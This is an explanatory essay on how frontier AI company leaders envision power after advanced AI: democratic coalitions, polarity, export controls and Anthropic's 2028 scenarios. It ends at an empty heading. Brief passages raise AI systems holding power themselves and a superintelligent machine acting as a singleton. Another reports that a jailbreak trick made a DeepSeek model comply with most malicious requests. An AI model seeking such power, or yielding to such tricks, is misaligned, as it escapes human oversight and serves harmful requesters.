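# A coalition of democracies or wide access for everyone: how frontier AI companies picture power after advanced AI

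## The essays, and what it means to count centres of power

Several leaders of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models of their time, have published essays on the world they hope advanced AI will bring. The essays differ over who should hold power in that world. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), favoured an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), wanted superintelligence to become cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Although the first sounds like a plan to concentrate power and the second like a plan to spread it, whether they conflict depends on whose power one counts, what the power is over, and which years one has in mind.

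Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and his co-founders previously worked at Altman's company, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei wrote three of the main texts: *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026). On the day the third was published, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a sequel to the 2024 essay, written to jar its readers. Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* under its own name on 14 May 2026. Altman's essay dates from June 2025. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and senior figures at Microsoft and Google DeepMind have written in the same genre.

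All of these writers sell the technology whose effects they describe. Amodei acknowledged this awkwardness in 2024, when he wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that dwell on them "can come off like propagandists".

### The technology the essays assume

Amodei dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer and an internet connection, and works alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks. It has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The part of the definition that matters most for power is that the computers that trained the model can then run millions of copies of it, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies can work separately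 or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and whoever controls the data centre controls something like a population. Altman writes of "superintelligence" and gives no comparable list of properties, so the two men may mean slightly different things.

Compute means the chips and running time that go into AI. Companies need it to train a model and to run it for customers, and Anthropic considers it the most important ingredient. American companies design the most capable chips. Export controls are government limits on selling such chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries, in this case China. A company short of compute can make up some of the difference by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

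An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, including by removing the developer's safeguards, as Anthropic points out.

### Poles

Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* criticises politicians and investment banks for using the word "multipolar" loosely. For scholars of international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has three or more.

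Counting centres of power requires a test of what a great power is. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth use a test that goes back to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. A pole is a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their ends, and that excels in every component of those resources: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and the competence of its institutions. By this test, the world had at least four poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. They illustrate a single pole with figures for 2009, when the United States produced 23% of world output and spent 4.3% of its GDP on its military. That spending was 43% of the world total, compared with China's 7%.

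The test is open to dispute because some states pass it more clearly than others. In a reply to two defenders of the unipolar view, available on the Cato Institute's website, Joshua Shifrinson objected to requiring that a pole be roughly equal to the leader. He noted that historians count Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as great powers because they could influence the leading states in peace and make a good showing against them in war. Under his looser test, a country could trail the leader in AI by some distance and still be a pole.

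Polarity describes the resources states have rather than how far they get their way, so Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish it from hegemony and empire. Monteiro makes the distinction more sharply in *Unrest Assured*. In a unipolar system, states are still sovereign, with no ruler above them, and the weaker ones keep significant freedom of action. If the strongest state could control the external behaviour of all the others, Monteiro would call the system hegemonic and his theory would no longer apply. The United States had no equal after 1989, yet it fought four wars against other states in about two decades, over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq. Eight other countries had nuclear weapons, which Monteiro argues they could use to deter it.

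Amodei borrowed this vocabulary in 2025 and changed it in two ways. He wrote of a "bipolar world" if both the United States and China obtain the millions of chips that powerful AI requires, and of a "unipolar world" if only "the US and its allies" do. His pole can be a bloc, whereas the scholars' pole is a single state. He also counts poles by one resource, AI, whereas Waltz's test requires strength in all of them. The second change matters more because it assumes that a country ahead in AI will also come out ahead in armies and industry, which may not happen.

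### The singleton, and why a coalition is not one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a different concept, the singleton, for the extreme case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency would at least be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

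World government is only one way to meet the definition. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. A moral code would also qualify if everyone had reason to obey it and enforce it on others, and if it was detailed enough to make the whole world act in concert. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site, gives a looser definition in which humanity has to behave roughly like one coherent agent. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue many separate aims. Many parties, companies and cultures could flourish inside one, so their presence would not show that power at the top was divided.

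Polarity and the singleton are therefore different concepts, and neither is a special case of the other. Ten equally strong states that all followed one self-enforcing code would be multipolar in terms of resources, but would also form a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

The reverse combination is the one that matters for Amodei's proposal. If the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and a dozen other democracies were the only countries with powerful AI, and together they could outmatch everyone else, the world would be unipolar in Amodei's usage. Yet each member would still set its own taxes, command its own army and be able to leave. The countries outside would also govern themselves, and those with nuclear weapons might still be able to deter an attack. Nobody would hold the two powers on Bostrom's list.

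The coalition could lead a unipolar world without being a singleton. It would become one only if its members handed their most important decisions to a common authority, or fell under the control of one member, and whoever was in charge then kept every outsider from catching up. Powerful AI could make this change easier. Bostrom thought a leader with a decisive advantage in AI might be able to use it to hold others back. Amodei is also not confident that outsiders' nuclear deterrence would survive a country of geniuses, which might find ways to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches.

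Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. He also argues that a bad singleton would ruin the whole of civilisation. When a single state goes wrong today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run neighbours can serve as a model for reform, but none of these remedies would help against a bad singleton.

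The choice of word is also political. Amodei took "entente" from the title of a paper then forthcoming from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". By Monteiro's definitions, hegemony is a much larger ambition than unipolarity because it means controlling what other states do abroad. People who call the strategy "entente" and people who call it "hegemony" may therefore have different plans in mind.

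### Whose power, and power over what

Scholars of polarity count states, but the essayists also worry about other holders of power. Altman's sentence mentions a person, a company and a country. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democratic governments with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He also fears having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders. AI systems might also hold power themselves. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and says that as a national security adviser he would first want to know what they intend.

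We can infer little about the number of centres of power at one of these levels from the number at another. Suppose that only the United States and its allies have the chips for powerful AI, and that five American companies train models of about equal strength and compete for customers. This world has one pole among states but five centres among companies. Amodei's forecast is similar, since he took it as certain that several American companies would have the chips, whether or not China did. Among individuals, the count depends on the law and the engineering. Hundreds of millions of people may use the five models every day, while five chief executives, or one president with authority over all of them, can turn the models off. The number of AI systems is also uncertain, because a million copies of one model might behave as a million agents or as one.

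Dividing power among states may likewise not help the people who live in them. Amodei gives the example of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several great powers hold one another in check and each represses its own population. He thinks such regimes would be very hard to overthrow if every government had powerful AI and no citizens did.

It also matters what people hold. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that calls for the "democratisation of AI" can refer to its use, its development, its profits or its governance. These goals sometimes conflict, and the paper mainly warns against treating democratisation as only a matter of accessibility. Three categories are enough to compare the companies' visions. Control is the power to build AI, direct it or switch it off. Access is the ability to use it. Gains are a share of the wealth and health it produces. Control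 combines development and governance from Seger and colleagues' list, which loses some detail, since a company can build a model under rules that a legislature wrote.

Access to AI, control over it and the gains from it can easily be distributed differently. ChatGPT combines wide access with narrow control, since hundreds of millions of people use it but OpenAI's staff decide what goes into the model. Altman himself observed that a small misalignment, multiplied by that many users, can do a great deal of harm. Amodei separates control from gains in a footnote on China, where he writes that everyone should benefit from AI, including people in authoritarian countries, and that export controls aim to keep those countries from military dominance. Open-weight release spreads some control along with access, because people can change the model they have downloaded, but it does not give them the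 compute to train the next one.

A promise of wide access leaves open who will be in charge. Altman would give users a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", but he does not propose a body to set those bounds.

### The transition and what comes after it

The essays also mix two periods, the years in which powerful AI arrives and the settled order that follows. Amodei's coalition seeks a clear advantage during the transition, "even just a temporary one". A paragraph later he hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting order in which democracies keep the upper hand, named after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. In his 2025 essay, he suggests that a temporary lead might become durable through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If he is right, a stopgap could become a permanent arrangement that no one had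 chosen as such. Anthropic was more guarded in 2026, when it rejected the image of a race with a finish line and described an ongoing contest for advantage instead.

The longer an order lasts, the more its faults matter. Ikenberry and colleagues expected unipolarity to give way eventually to another distribution of power, as earlier distributions had. Bostrom thought a singleton with good enough surveillance might remain stable forever.

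Altman proposes two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means being able to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second, to be taken only after the first, is to make superintelligence cheap and widespread. He does not say who should hold the technology during the first step, though it would most likely be the few companies able to build it.

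His call for dispersal therefore applies to a later period than Amodei's call for a lead. Someone could consistently want the democracies to lead while the technology is new and dangerous, and want it widely distributed once it is safe. The two goals would conflict if alignment takes much longer to solve than powerful AI takes to build, or if the countries that lead in the first period don't want to give up their lead in the second.

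## Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies

Amodei's case for a democratic lead rests on his view that AI will not necessarily favour democracy. Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about subjects such as disease and poverty, where he thinks powerful AI will bring improvement almost by its nature. On peace and government, he sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy in the same way, because it can help both sides of a conflict.

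Amodei points to past hopes that failed. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought they had put war behind them. Around 1990, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of "the End of History", the final triumph of liberal democracy, which has not come. American policymakers believed that free trade would liberalise China. Many people expected the internet to weaken dictators, but according to some theories it helped them. Amodei worries that AI could help them too, since it will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

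Amodei concludes that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. Otherwise authoritarian states might overpower them, or use AI to abuse their own people. A stronger army can deter an invasion, but it does not stop a government from reading its citizens' messages. Amodei's plan therefore also has to influence the internal politics of other countries, and he has the least evidence for that part.

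### The stick and the carrot

Amodei called the entente strategy his "current guess" at the best way to get the upper hand. The coalition would first secure the supply chain for advanced chips, which no country controls alone. O'Keefe (2024) estimated in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the chain's value. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The American government therefore needs other governments' help to keep such chips from a rival, which gives it a practical reason to want a coalition, apart from any attachment to democracy.

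The coalition's companies would train larger models as soon as they could, while the coalition blocked or delayed its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.

The coalition would offer more and more countries a share in what powerful AI produces, in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Under that program, the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses of it.

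The benefits on offer could be very large. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Growth at that rate would make an economy about six times larger in ten years. He also guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

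In that part of the essay, however, he does not treat these benefits as a reward. He writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. A few pages later, he treats the same benefits as something to trade for political support. The two positions are compatible if, for example, the coalition gives medicines to everyone and reserves its best models for supporters. But Amodei does not say which benefits would be conditional, so it is unclear what poor people living under an unfriendly government would receive.

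The last part of the plan is to make staying outside the coalition increasingly disadvantageous. A democracy that joins early gives up little, since it already supports the coalition's aims. Each new member leaves those outside with one fewer ally, supplier or customer. The remaining opponents find it harder to catch up, and they miss more of the benefits as AI improves. Amodei hopes that eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same deal as everyone else. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return they would receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy.

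For the plan to work, an adversary's leaders have to believe that they cannot catch up with the coalition and that it will keep its promises once they stop trying, but they don't have to change their minds about democracy. Amodei acknowledges that the plan would require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and pressure.

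Amodei doesn't make clear what the last countries to join would have to accept. Earlier members support promoting democracy, but he asks the final opponents only to stop competing with democracies, so an autocracy might be able to accept those terms and remain an autocracy.

### "Eternal 1991" and free information

If the plan worked, democracies would be strong enough to stop autocracies from undermining, conquering or sabotaging them, and might be able to turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage. Amodei calls this an "eternal 1991", after the year when Fukuyama's prediction looked plausible, and he hopes AI could make that prediction come true for good. Since he has just listed the same prediction among the failed hopes, he must think a deliberate strategy could achieve what economic growth and trade did not.

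Even if democracies were dominant abroad, many people would still live under autocracies. Amodei suggests that once democracies control the most powerful AI, the technology "may actually structurally favor democracy everywhere". This comes close to reversing his first premise, because it would make AI's effect on politics depend on who leads in AI.

Amodei reasons that democratic governments could use their superior AI to win an information war. They could counter the propaganda of autocracies, and might also supply news and AI services through channels that autocracies lacked the technical ability to block or monitor. He thinks they would probably not need propaganda of their own, because free information would be enough.

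It would do so by creating common knowledge. Many people may privately dislike a regime but do nothing because they do not know how many others feel the same or whether they would act. Amodei cites Srđa Popović as someone who can overcome this problem. Popović helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia and has written about the techniques involved. Amodei imagines a superhumanly effective AI version of him in everyone's pocket. He also expects better mental health, well-being and education to help, since all three are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders.

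The evidence for this is weak. Education correlates with distrust of strongmen, but we can't infer from that what will happen when AI improves education under a strongman. One successful revolution is too little evidence to show how often Popović's techniques work. The closest precedent is the internet, which Amodei himself thinks may have favoured autocrats. He answers that autocrats would be unable to censor the channel this time, but that assumes a lasting technical advantage over governments trying hard to remove it. He does say that the struggle would be long and victory is not assured.

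The idea also changes the bargain, because a ruler who gave up competing abroad might still find the coalition supplying his opponents with tools at home. Amodei was blunter in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", while ruling out mass surveillance and propaganda by democracies against their own citizens.

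### The design of June 2026

The 2024 essay gave the coalition only a few paragraphs. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, explains in more detail what its members would do. Amodei thinks AI will reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. A virtual country of 100 million geniuses, he argues, could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, and another 10 million each to making drones, developing weapons and analysing intelligence. He therefore rejects the view that AI is mainly a matter for trade policy, in which a country's aim is to get others to use its technology.

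Amodei writes that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The comparison equates three years of AI progress with more than four centuries of progress in weapons, and he gives no calculation to support it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used a milder comparison two years earlier. In *Situational Awareness*, under the title *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Both men expect a short lead to be decisive, but the technological gaps they compare it to differ by a factor of more than ten, which suggests how rough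 such comparisons are. In Anthropic's own scenarios from the previous month, the lead was 12 to 24 months.

Amodei sets the coalition six goals. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. He calls two bills then pending in the United States, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, so that companies could more easily comply with all of them. Their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against threats such as terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. They would spread AI's economic benefits among themselves and help bring them to developing countries, for instance by harmonising the approval of new drugs. They would defend one another, and together make sure they had enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power. They would also coordinate their responses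 to job losses, because an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

The remaining goal is a condition of entry, which would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei recommends for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically and limits on the government buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Another safeguard would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

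The coalition would "rest on coordination among sovereign states". It would start with like-minded democracies, then admit countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet its standards. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If it does not, he thinks the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

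The entry condition conflicts with members' sovereignty, since few matters are more internal to a state than how its government treats its own citizens. States accept limits on their sovereignty when they sign human rights treaties, so the two can coexist, but someone has to decide whether a member is complying, and Amodei does not say who. O'Keefe's plan faces the same difficulty. Under it, an international body sets standards that each member writes into its own law. The body's inspectors and the other members check compliance, and a state that fails risks expulsion and the loss of its access to advanced chips and AI software.

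The later design is friendlier than the 2024 version in some respects. Amodei no longer uses the words "stick" and "carrot", and he writes of mutual defence instead of military superiority. A country can qualify by restraining its own use of AI, which is a more definite test than supporting a strategy to promote democracy. The new test is also harder for an autocracy that relies on surveillance to meet, because it could no longer join simply by ceasing to compete. Amodei still wants to increase the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion until outsiders give way.

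The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. This description fits the proposal's rules on chips and defence but leaves out its hope that every country will join. The Cold War also included offers to outsiders, though, and Amodei took one of them, Atoms for Peace, as a model.

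### Where the idea came from

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei credited the strategy's name and roughly the whole plan to the forthcoming RAND paper. RAND does not appear to have published anything called "entente strategy". It may have abandoned the paper, renamed it or circulated it privately.

The published proposal closest to Amodei's came out two months after his essay. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States and its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The Hoover Institution at Stanford published the report, but one of its four authors, Jason Matheny, was president and chief executive of RAND. Amodei later thanked Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for comments on drafts of his June 2026 essay.

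It is probably not the paper he had in mind, because it recommends something narrower. Zelikow and colleagues propose a small group of allies, built around the American and British AI safety institutes, to find out what hostile states could do with advanced AI and to prepare defences. A larger group would include countries that supply chips and computing, and China could join it by setting up its own safety institute. The widest group would share scientific findings with the rest of the world.

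They discuss a bargain in which leading countries share AI's benefits with states that accept safeguards, but take no position on it. They say that Atoms for Peace had notable failures as well as successes, and they think it premature to copy nuclear arrangements that divide countries into "haves" and "have nots". Amodei's strategy depends on such a division, at least until the countries outside the coalition join it.

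Tegmark attributed the name "entente" to RAND as well as to Amodei, but it would also be a mistake to treat the entente as RAND's official view. Mazarr and Agachi's (2025) RAND report, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, sets out six possible types of strategy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticises the idea of a sprint to AGI and instead recommends a long effort to spread the use of AI.

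Aschenbrenner had already proposed most of the strategy in June 2024, including the coalition, the military lead and the offer to rivals, though he gave more weight to safety. He argued that a lead of about two years would give democracies time to slow down at a dangerous moment and make sure they could control their AI systems, while a lead of two months would not. He rejected an early arms control treaty because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it and racing ahead for a few months.

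His terms for China were also different. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would agree to safety rules and to stopping the spread of dangerous systems. A Chinese leader might find this easier to accept than Amodei's plan because it would leave the Communist Party in charge at home, but it would do much less for the people the Party governs.

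Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over AI development. Part IV of *Situational Awareness*, *The Project*, forecast that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily and that a coalition of democracies would form. When Dubach checked the forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026, neither had happened, and American export controls had become looser. Amodei was therefore still proposing a coalition that did not exist when he published his June essay.

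O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI for more than four years, published his plan in July 2024. He also wanted the United States and its allies to use their hold on the chip supply, but mainly to prevent catastrophes. Countries would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits and keep chips from states that refused to do the same. The benefits might include subsidised use of AI models, computing power, training or cash. Most states willing to follow the rules could join, and he left undecided whether they had to be democracies. He thought the arrangement would be much weaker without China if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips.

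The idea of such an alliance is older than the current excitement about AI. In 2021, *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, from the American research organisation CNAS, recommended a technology alliance as the best way for technologically advanced democracies to keep their lead. CNAS was worried about China and the spread of technology that helps authoritarian governments, and noted that no country could deal with these problems alone. The plans of 2024 added an offer to the countries on the losing side and the expectation that a lead in one technology could soon settle the military balance. Amodei names only the RAND paper as a source for the strategy, so the resemblance does not prove that he borrowed from any of these writers.

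### From two blocs to one

Amodei counts blocs, and his vision begins with two, the democratic coalition and its authoritarian adversaries. If his strategy succeeds, the democratic coalition becomes dominant and the world is unipolar in his sense. If every country then joins, no rival bloc remains. The world would still not be a singleton as long as each state kept authority over its own affairs, but it could come close if a few members controlled the chip supply and could expel any member that disobeyed them.

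At every stage, the coalition attaches conditions to sharing AI's benefits and keeps control from outsiders. A country that stays out gets no chips and no part in setting the rules. Control within the coalition is more widely spread than in the 2024 version, because members would share chips and chipmaking machines and could in principle train their own powerful models. The United States would still start far ahead, because most of the leading AI companies are American. None of the six goals gives other members any influence over how those companies' models are used, beyond the common safety rules and the ban on repression.

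Sharing chips becomes awkward if the coalition attracts its former opponents. If China joined, the 2026 terms would give it a claim to the same chips and equipment as everyone else, and so it would regain the means to compete. O'Keefe saw this danger in his own plan and warned that a state might accept shared computing power or the parameters of trained models, then leave the agreement and keep what it had received. Medicines and cheap access to a model running in someone else's data centre carry less of that risk, but they leave the receiving country dependent on the coalition.

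## Anthropic's scenarios of one bloc ahead or two blocs level

Amodei's coalition is worth pursuing only if a world where democracies lead is much better than one where they are level with their rivals. He first described these as separate futures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in late January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released its R1 model, built on an earlier model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and had reportedly cost only $6 million to train. Shares in Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Limits on selling chips to China might seem pointless if a Chinese company could do this well with so little money.

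Amodei argued that the limits mattered more than ever. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling by a factor of about four a year, so a cheaper model was roughly in line with the trend, and the only surprise was that a Chinese company had got there first. When a discovery halves the cost of training, companies spend the same money or more on a smarter model, because it is worth so much to them. Chips therefore remain scarce however efficient training becomes. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Powerful AI would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

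His bipolar and unipolar worlds differ only in whether China gets those millions of chips. In the bipolar world, where the two countries start level in AI, he thought China could probably put more talent, money and attention into military uses than the United States would. With its large industrial base, China might then take a commanding lead in everything. He said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last, even though those ahead could use AI to build better AI.

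Much of this argument depends on the claim that China would gain more from a level start, which Amodei covered in two sentences. If two level powers stayed level, the case for a lead would need some reason other than the fear of losing, and he offered one a year later.

### Why Amodei distrusts a balance of power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He then considers what might protect the weaker side.

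Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate for a deterrent, but Amodei worries that AI could threaten submarines and satellites and manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Deterrence might also fail even if the weapons still worked. An attacker could take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. Or it could send a swarm of drones and bet that its victim would not start a nuclear war over them. Amodei concedes that all of this may prove infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. His reasoning applies equally to China if the United States is ahead.

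Amodei argues that the weaker side's defences, such as its own drones or better computer security, would work only if it had comparably powerful AI. Even if attack and defence are evenly matched in some field, he expects the country with the best AI to overcome everyone else's defences.

His argument so far seems to favour a balance of power, since a country can be safe only if its AI is about as good as its rivals'. But he doubts a balance would last, because recursive self-improvement could make the leader impossible to catch. He wrote that AI was already speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic and might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. He wants to make sure that no authoritarian country reaches that point first.

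His last objection, which he illustrates with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, applies even if the balance holds. Today's dictators need soldiers, police and censors, some of whom will refuse to go beyond a certain point, but AI systems might not refuse. The blocs could therefore be at peace with each other while people inside an authoritarian bloc had no way to end its repression.

This is an objection to autocracies having powerful AI at all, whether or not a rival matches them. It would not apply to two equally strong democracies. A democratic lead would not be enough to answer it, because if China built powerful AI two years after the United States, Chinese citizens would be protected for only those two years. Amodei believes that export controls can delay China by no more than a few years, after which it will make its own chips.

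The leading coalition would therefore have to use the time. Amodei says it could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. He also wants an international taboo strong enough that some uses of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda would count as crimes against humanity. He raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. But he does not explain how outsiders would restrain the police of a country with nuclear weapons.

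Amodei also suggests that democracies could "spend" the lead on building powerful AI more carefully, much as Aschenbrenner had proposed. But each month spent on caution shortens the lead by a month, while making the lead permanent requires using it to speed up progress. He wants democracies to take more care and still win comfortably, so he must think a lead of a few years would be long enough for both.

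### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* turned these worlds into forecasts. The scenarios were also an argument about a policy that Washington was still making. The paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out. Washington had recently loosened its controls. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), a rule issued in January would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce that year.

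Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the rest of the world's economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

It considers intelligence the most important, partly because better models are easier to sell. It names resilience but does not discuss it further.

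In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, and each new partner enlarges both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. The United States also gains leverage over China on trade and AI governance.

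In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them more effectively than the United States uses its own, especially in its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers get further into essential systems in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, adequate models in data centres around the world, particularly in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

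Anthropic's introduction to the paper warns that China might even overtake America, but in the bad scenario it does not. American models lead by about as much as Anthropic reported in May 2026, when it put them at least several months ahead. The scenario is therefore largely the present continued for two years, with stronger models on both sides and faster adoption in China. Anthropic fears that the existing lead is too small.

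Anthropic's best example of why a lead of months matters is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Instead, a lead of several months was enough for defenders to start work first.

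Anthropic also thinks a close race is bad for safety because it puts pressure on companies to release models sooner and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take less care, but they do not suggest that American developers would take more care if China were further behind. American developers would still be racing one another, and Amodei proposes to manage that race through regulation and industry standards.

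The fronts could also combine in ways that neither scenario describes. Anthropic says that China might make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. But the paper has no scenario in which America has a large lead in models and China succeeds on every other front. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding also rejects the choice between two futures.

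### The chips that decide between them

Anthropic expects compute to determine which scenario comes true. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached the same percentages by assuming that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as in his median case, which put Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's total, falling to 1% by 2027. Anthropic is therefore using a high estimate for Huawei. But the estimate covers only new chips from the two companies and leaves out any American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

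Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. A month earlier, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) had put the existing ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If both figures measure the same thing, tighter controls would preserve the American advantage but add little to it. The figures may not be comparable, however, because such ratios depend heavily on what one counts. For chips made in 2026 alone, the research organisation IFP estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times with no exports or smuggling, and of 1.2 to 6.7 times with unrestricted sales of the H200.

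Chinese companies' models are less far behind than their shortage of chips would suggest. Anthropic acknowledges the companies' talent but attributes their progress mainly to two ways around the export controls. One is gaining access to American chips despite the controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because American law restricts the sale of the chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic's paper came out.

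The other way is distillation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic therefore recommends that the American government stop smuggling and remote access, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and pay for better enforcement. It also wants a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and easier sharing of information about them between companies and the government. It wants the government to promote exports of American AI so that other countries don't come to depend on China's.

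The last recommendation is about winning customers outside China, so it need not conflict with *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei objects to sales to China. In that essay he ridicules the idea that America wins by spreading its technology around the world, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

### An allied lead with only American labs

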